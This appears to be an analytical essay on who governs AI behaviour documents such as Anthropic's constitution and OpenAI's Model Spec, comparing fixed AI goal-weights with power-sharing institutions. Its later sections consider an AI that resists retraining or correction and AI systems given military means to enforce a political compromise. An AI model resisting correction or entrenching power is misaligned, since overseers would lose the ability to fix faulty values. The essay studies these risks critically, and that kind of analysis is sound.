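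Anthropic decides on changes to Claude's constitution. It consulted outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, as well as earlier Claude models, according to the technology news site The Decoder, but none of them had a vote. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic should always consult Amanda Askell, the main author, and the latest Claude Opus model, and announce publicly if it overrides either. Both would have a right to be heard but no veto. He doesn't want a procedure as demanding as ratification by three quarters of the US states.

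OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final version. The company says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, and an earlier OpenAI post described pilot studies with about 1,000 people. The public can therefore influence the Model Spec, but OpenAI makes the final decision.

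OpenAI and Anthropic both rank the sources of instructions rather than using a weighted sum of the kind that Critch and Russell analyse. OpenAI's instructions generally take priority over those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions take priority over users', although users can override many default settings. Anthropic has a similar order but asks Claude to weigh its priorities together instead of applying them mechanically.

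*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, objects that Anthropic alone decides what its document says, and that such a thorough document appears to settle questions that should stay open to democratic debate. The first objection is sound, since people outside the company can't amend the text. The second is less convincing, because a shorter document would leave the same company in charge and give critics less to examine. OpenAI similarly argues for published rules because they force a developer to make changes explicit.

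An AI system's behaviour and the document that sets out its goals can also change separately. OpenAI says that its models may lag behind the Model Spec because training takes time, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour and can't cover every situation. Developers can also alter behaviour through a system prompt, a set of instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. An article in Lawfare notes that these prompts can change rapidly and that some companies don't publish them. Checking whether an AI system still serves its parties as agreed therefore requires looking at its behaviour as well as the document.

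### Where the comparison with institutions breaks down

None of these works tests an AI system against the history of voting institutions, so the comparison is an inference. Fixing an AI system's goals is a stronger commitment than fixing vote shares. Maronite deputies in 1970 held a share of seats set in 1943 but could vote on the issues of 1970, whereas a system maximising utility functions written in 1943 would still be pursuing the aims of 1943. Designers could fix only the weights and let each party report its current aims, but each party would then have a reason to exaggerate how much it cared.

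An AI system that controlled the relevant decisions might also differ from the institutions by applying its weights every time. In the institutional cases, people often worked around a rule they could not amend, as NATO did over Yugoslavia, or left it unenforced, as Lebanon's leaders did with the promised end to sectarian seats. Consistent enforcement would help a weak party whose partners would otherwise ignore its share, as Turkish Cypriots suspected Greek Cypriots of doing with civil service posts. But it would also remove the informal adjustments that kept some outdated arrangements working, such as Lebanon's bargain at Doha.

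*AGI and Lock-In* suggests that such a system might be harder to overthrow because an institution run by loyal AI systems would not depend on soldiers and officials who could desert it. Past governments did, as when Lebanon's army broke up in 1976. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that rival groups could design AI systems around a compromise and give them the military means to enforce it. This could solve the commitment problem, because a party that grew stronger could no longer demand new terms. But each party would have to give up its own means of resistance and rely on a system whose loyalty it could not yet fully verify, so a party that distrusts a written guarantee might distrust this one more.

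Power could also shift faster. Finnveden and his co-authors expect AGI to speed up technological and social change, because computers can do cognitive work much faster than people. In Powell's model, sudden shifts are the dangerous ones. If that holds here, a five-year interval between reviews, like the IMF's, could be too long, though neither source says so. If the parties kept their own armed forces, the agreed weights might be badly out of date before the first review.

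The biggest weakness in the analogy is that AI systems can be retrained. Changing the states' equal votes in the US Senate would require persuading many legislatures, but a company or government that controls an AI system's training can change its goals without asking the other parties, and perhaps without their noticing. A promise to keep each party's weight fixed then lasts only as long as the controller is willing to keep it. Retraining may become harder over time. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts, but has not shown, that beyond a certain point, reversing a model's settled preferences will increasingly damage its other abilities. It proposes to test this by retraining models to drop a learned refusal and measuring how far their scores on a reasoning test fall. Even if the prediction is correct, a controller could still replace the model with a new one.

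### Fixed goals as protection against capture

The ease of retraining is also the best argument for fixing some goals. If one party can change the system whenever it likes, the others have no secure share, and a system built to serve everyone could end up serving whoever seizes the company or its computers. In a milder case from 1941, the majority in Congress chose the apportionment formula that suited it.

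Two of the sources support firm commitments, though for broader purposes than protecting each party's weight. Anthropic says clear rules make sense where their absence would give people an incentive to manipulate the model, and it sets some limits that no user or operator can remove. *AGI and Lock-In* argues that some stability may be necessary to preserve basic rights and to stop worse values from becoming permanent. It suggests that an institution might do well to resist every change except those made through a few accepted routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

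But fixed goals preserve whatever the founders wrote, including their mistakes. If one party had controlled the drafting, they would also preserve that party's advantage. Anthropic cites this kind of uncertainty in asking Claude not to undermine human correction for now, since training is imperfect and could give a model harmful values that nobody intended. A model that resisted all retraining to protect the weaker parties would also resist retraining meant to fix a fault that harmed them.

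Protection against capture would therefore have to come mainly from control over retraining. The parties could, for example, store the system where none of them can alter it alone, require several of them to approve each change, and let outside inspectors confirm which version is running. None of the sources tests such an arrangement. If every party had to approve every change, each could block the correction of an outdated weight that favoured it, as Britain and France can block an amendment ending their vetoes. Requiring only a majority would make correction easier, but a party in the minority could lose the protection that had persuaded it to join.
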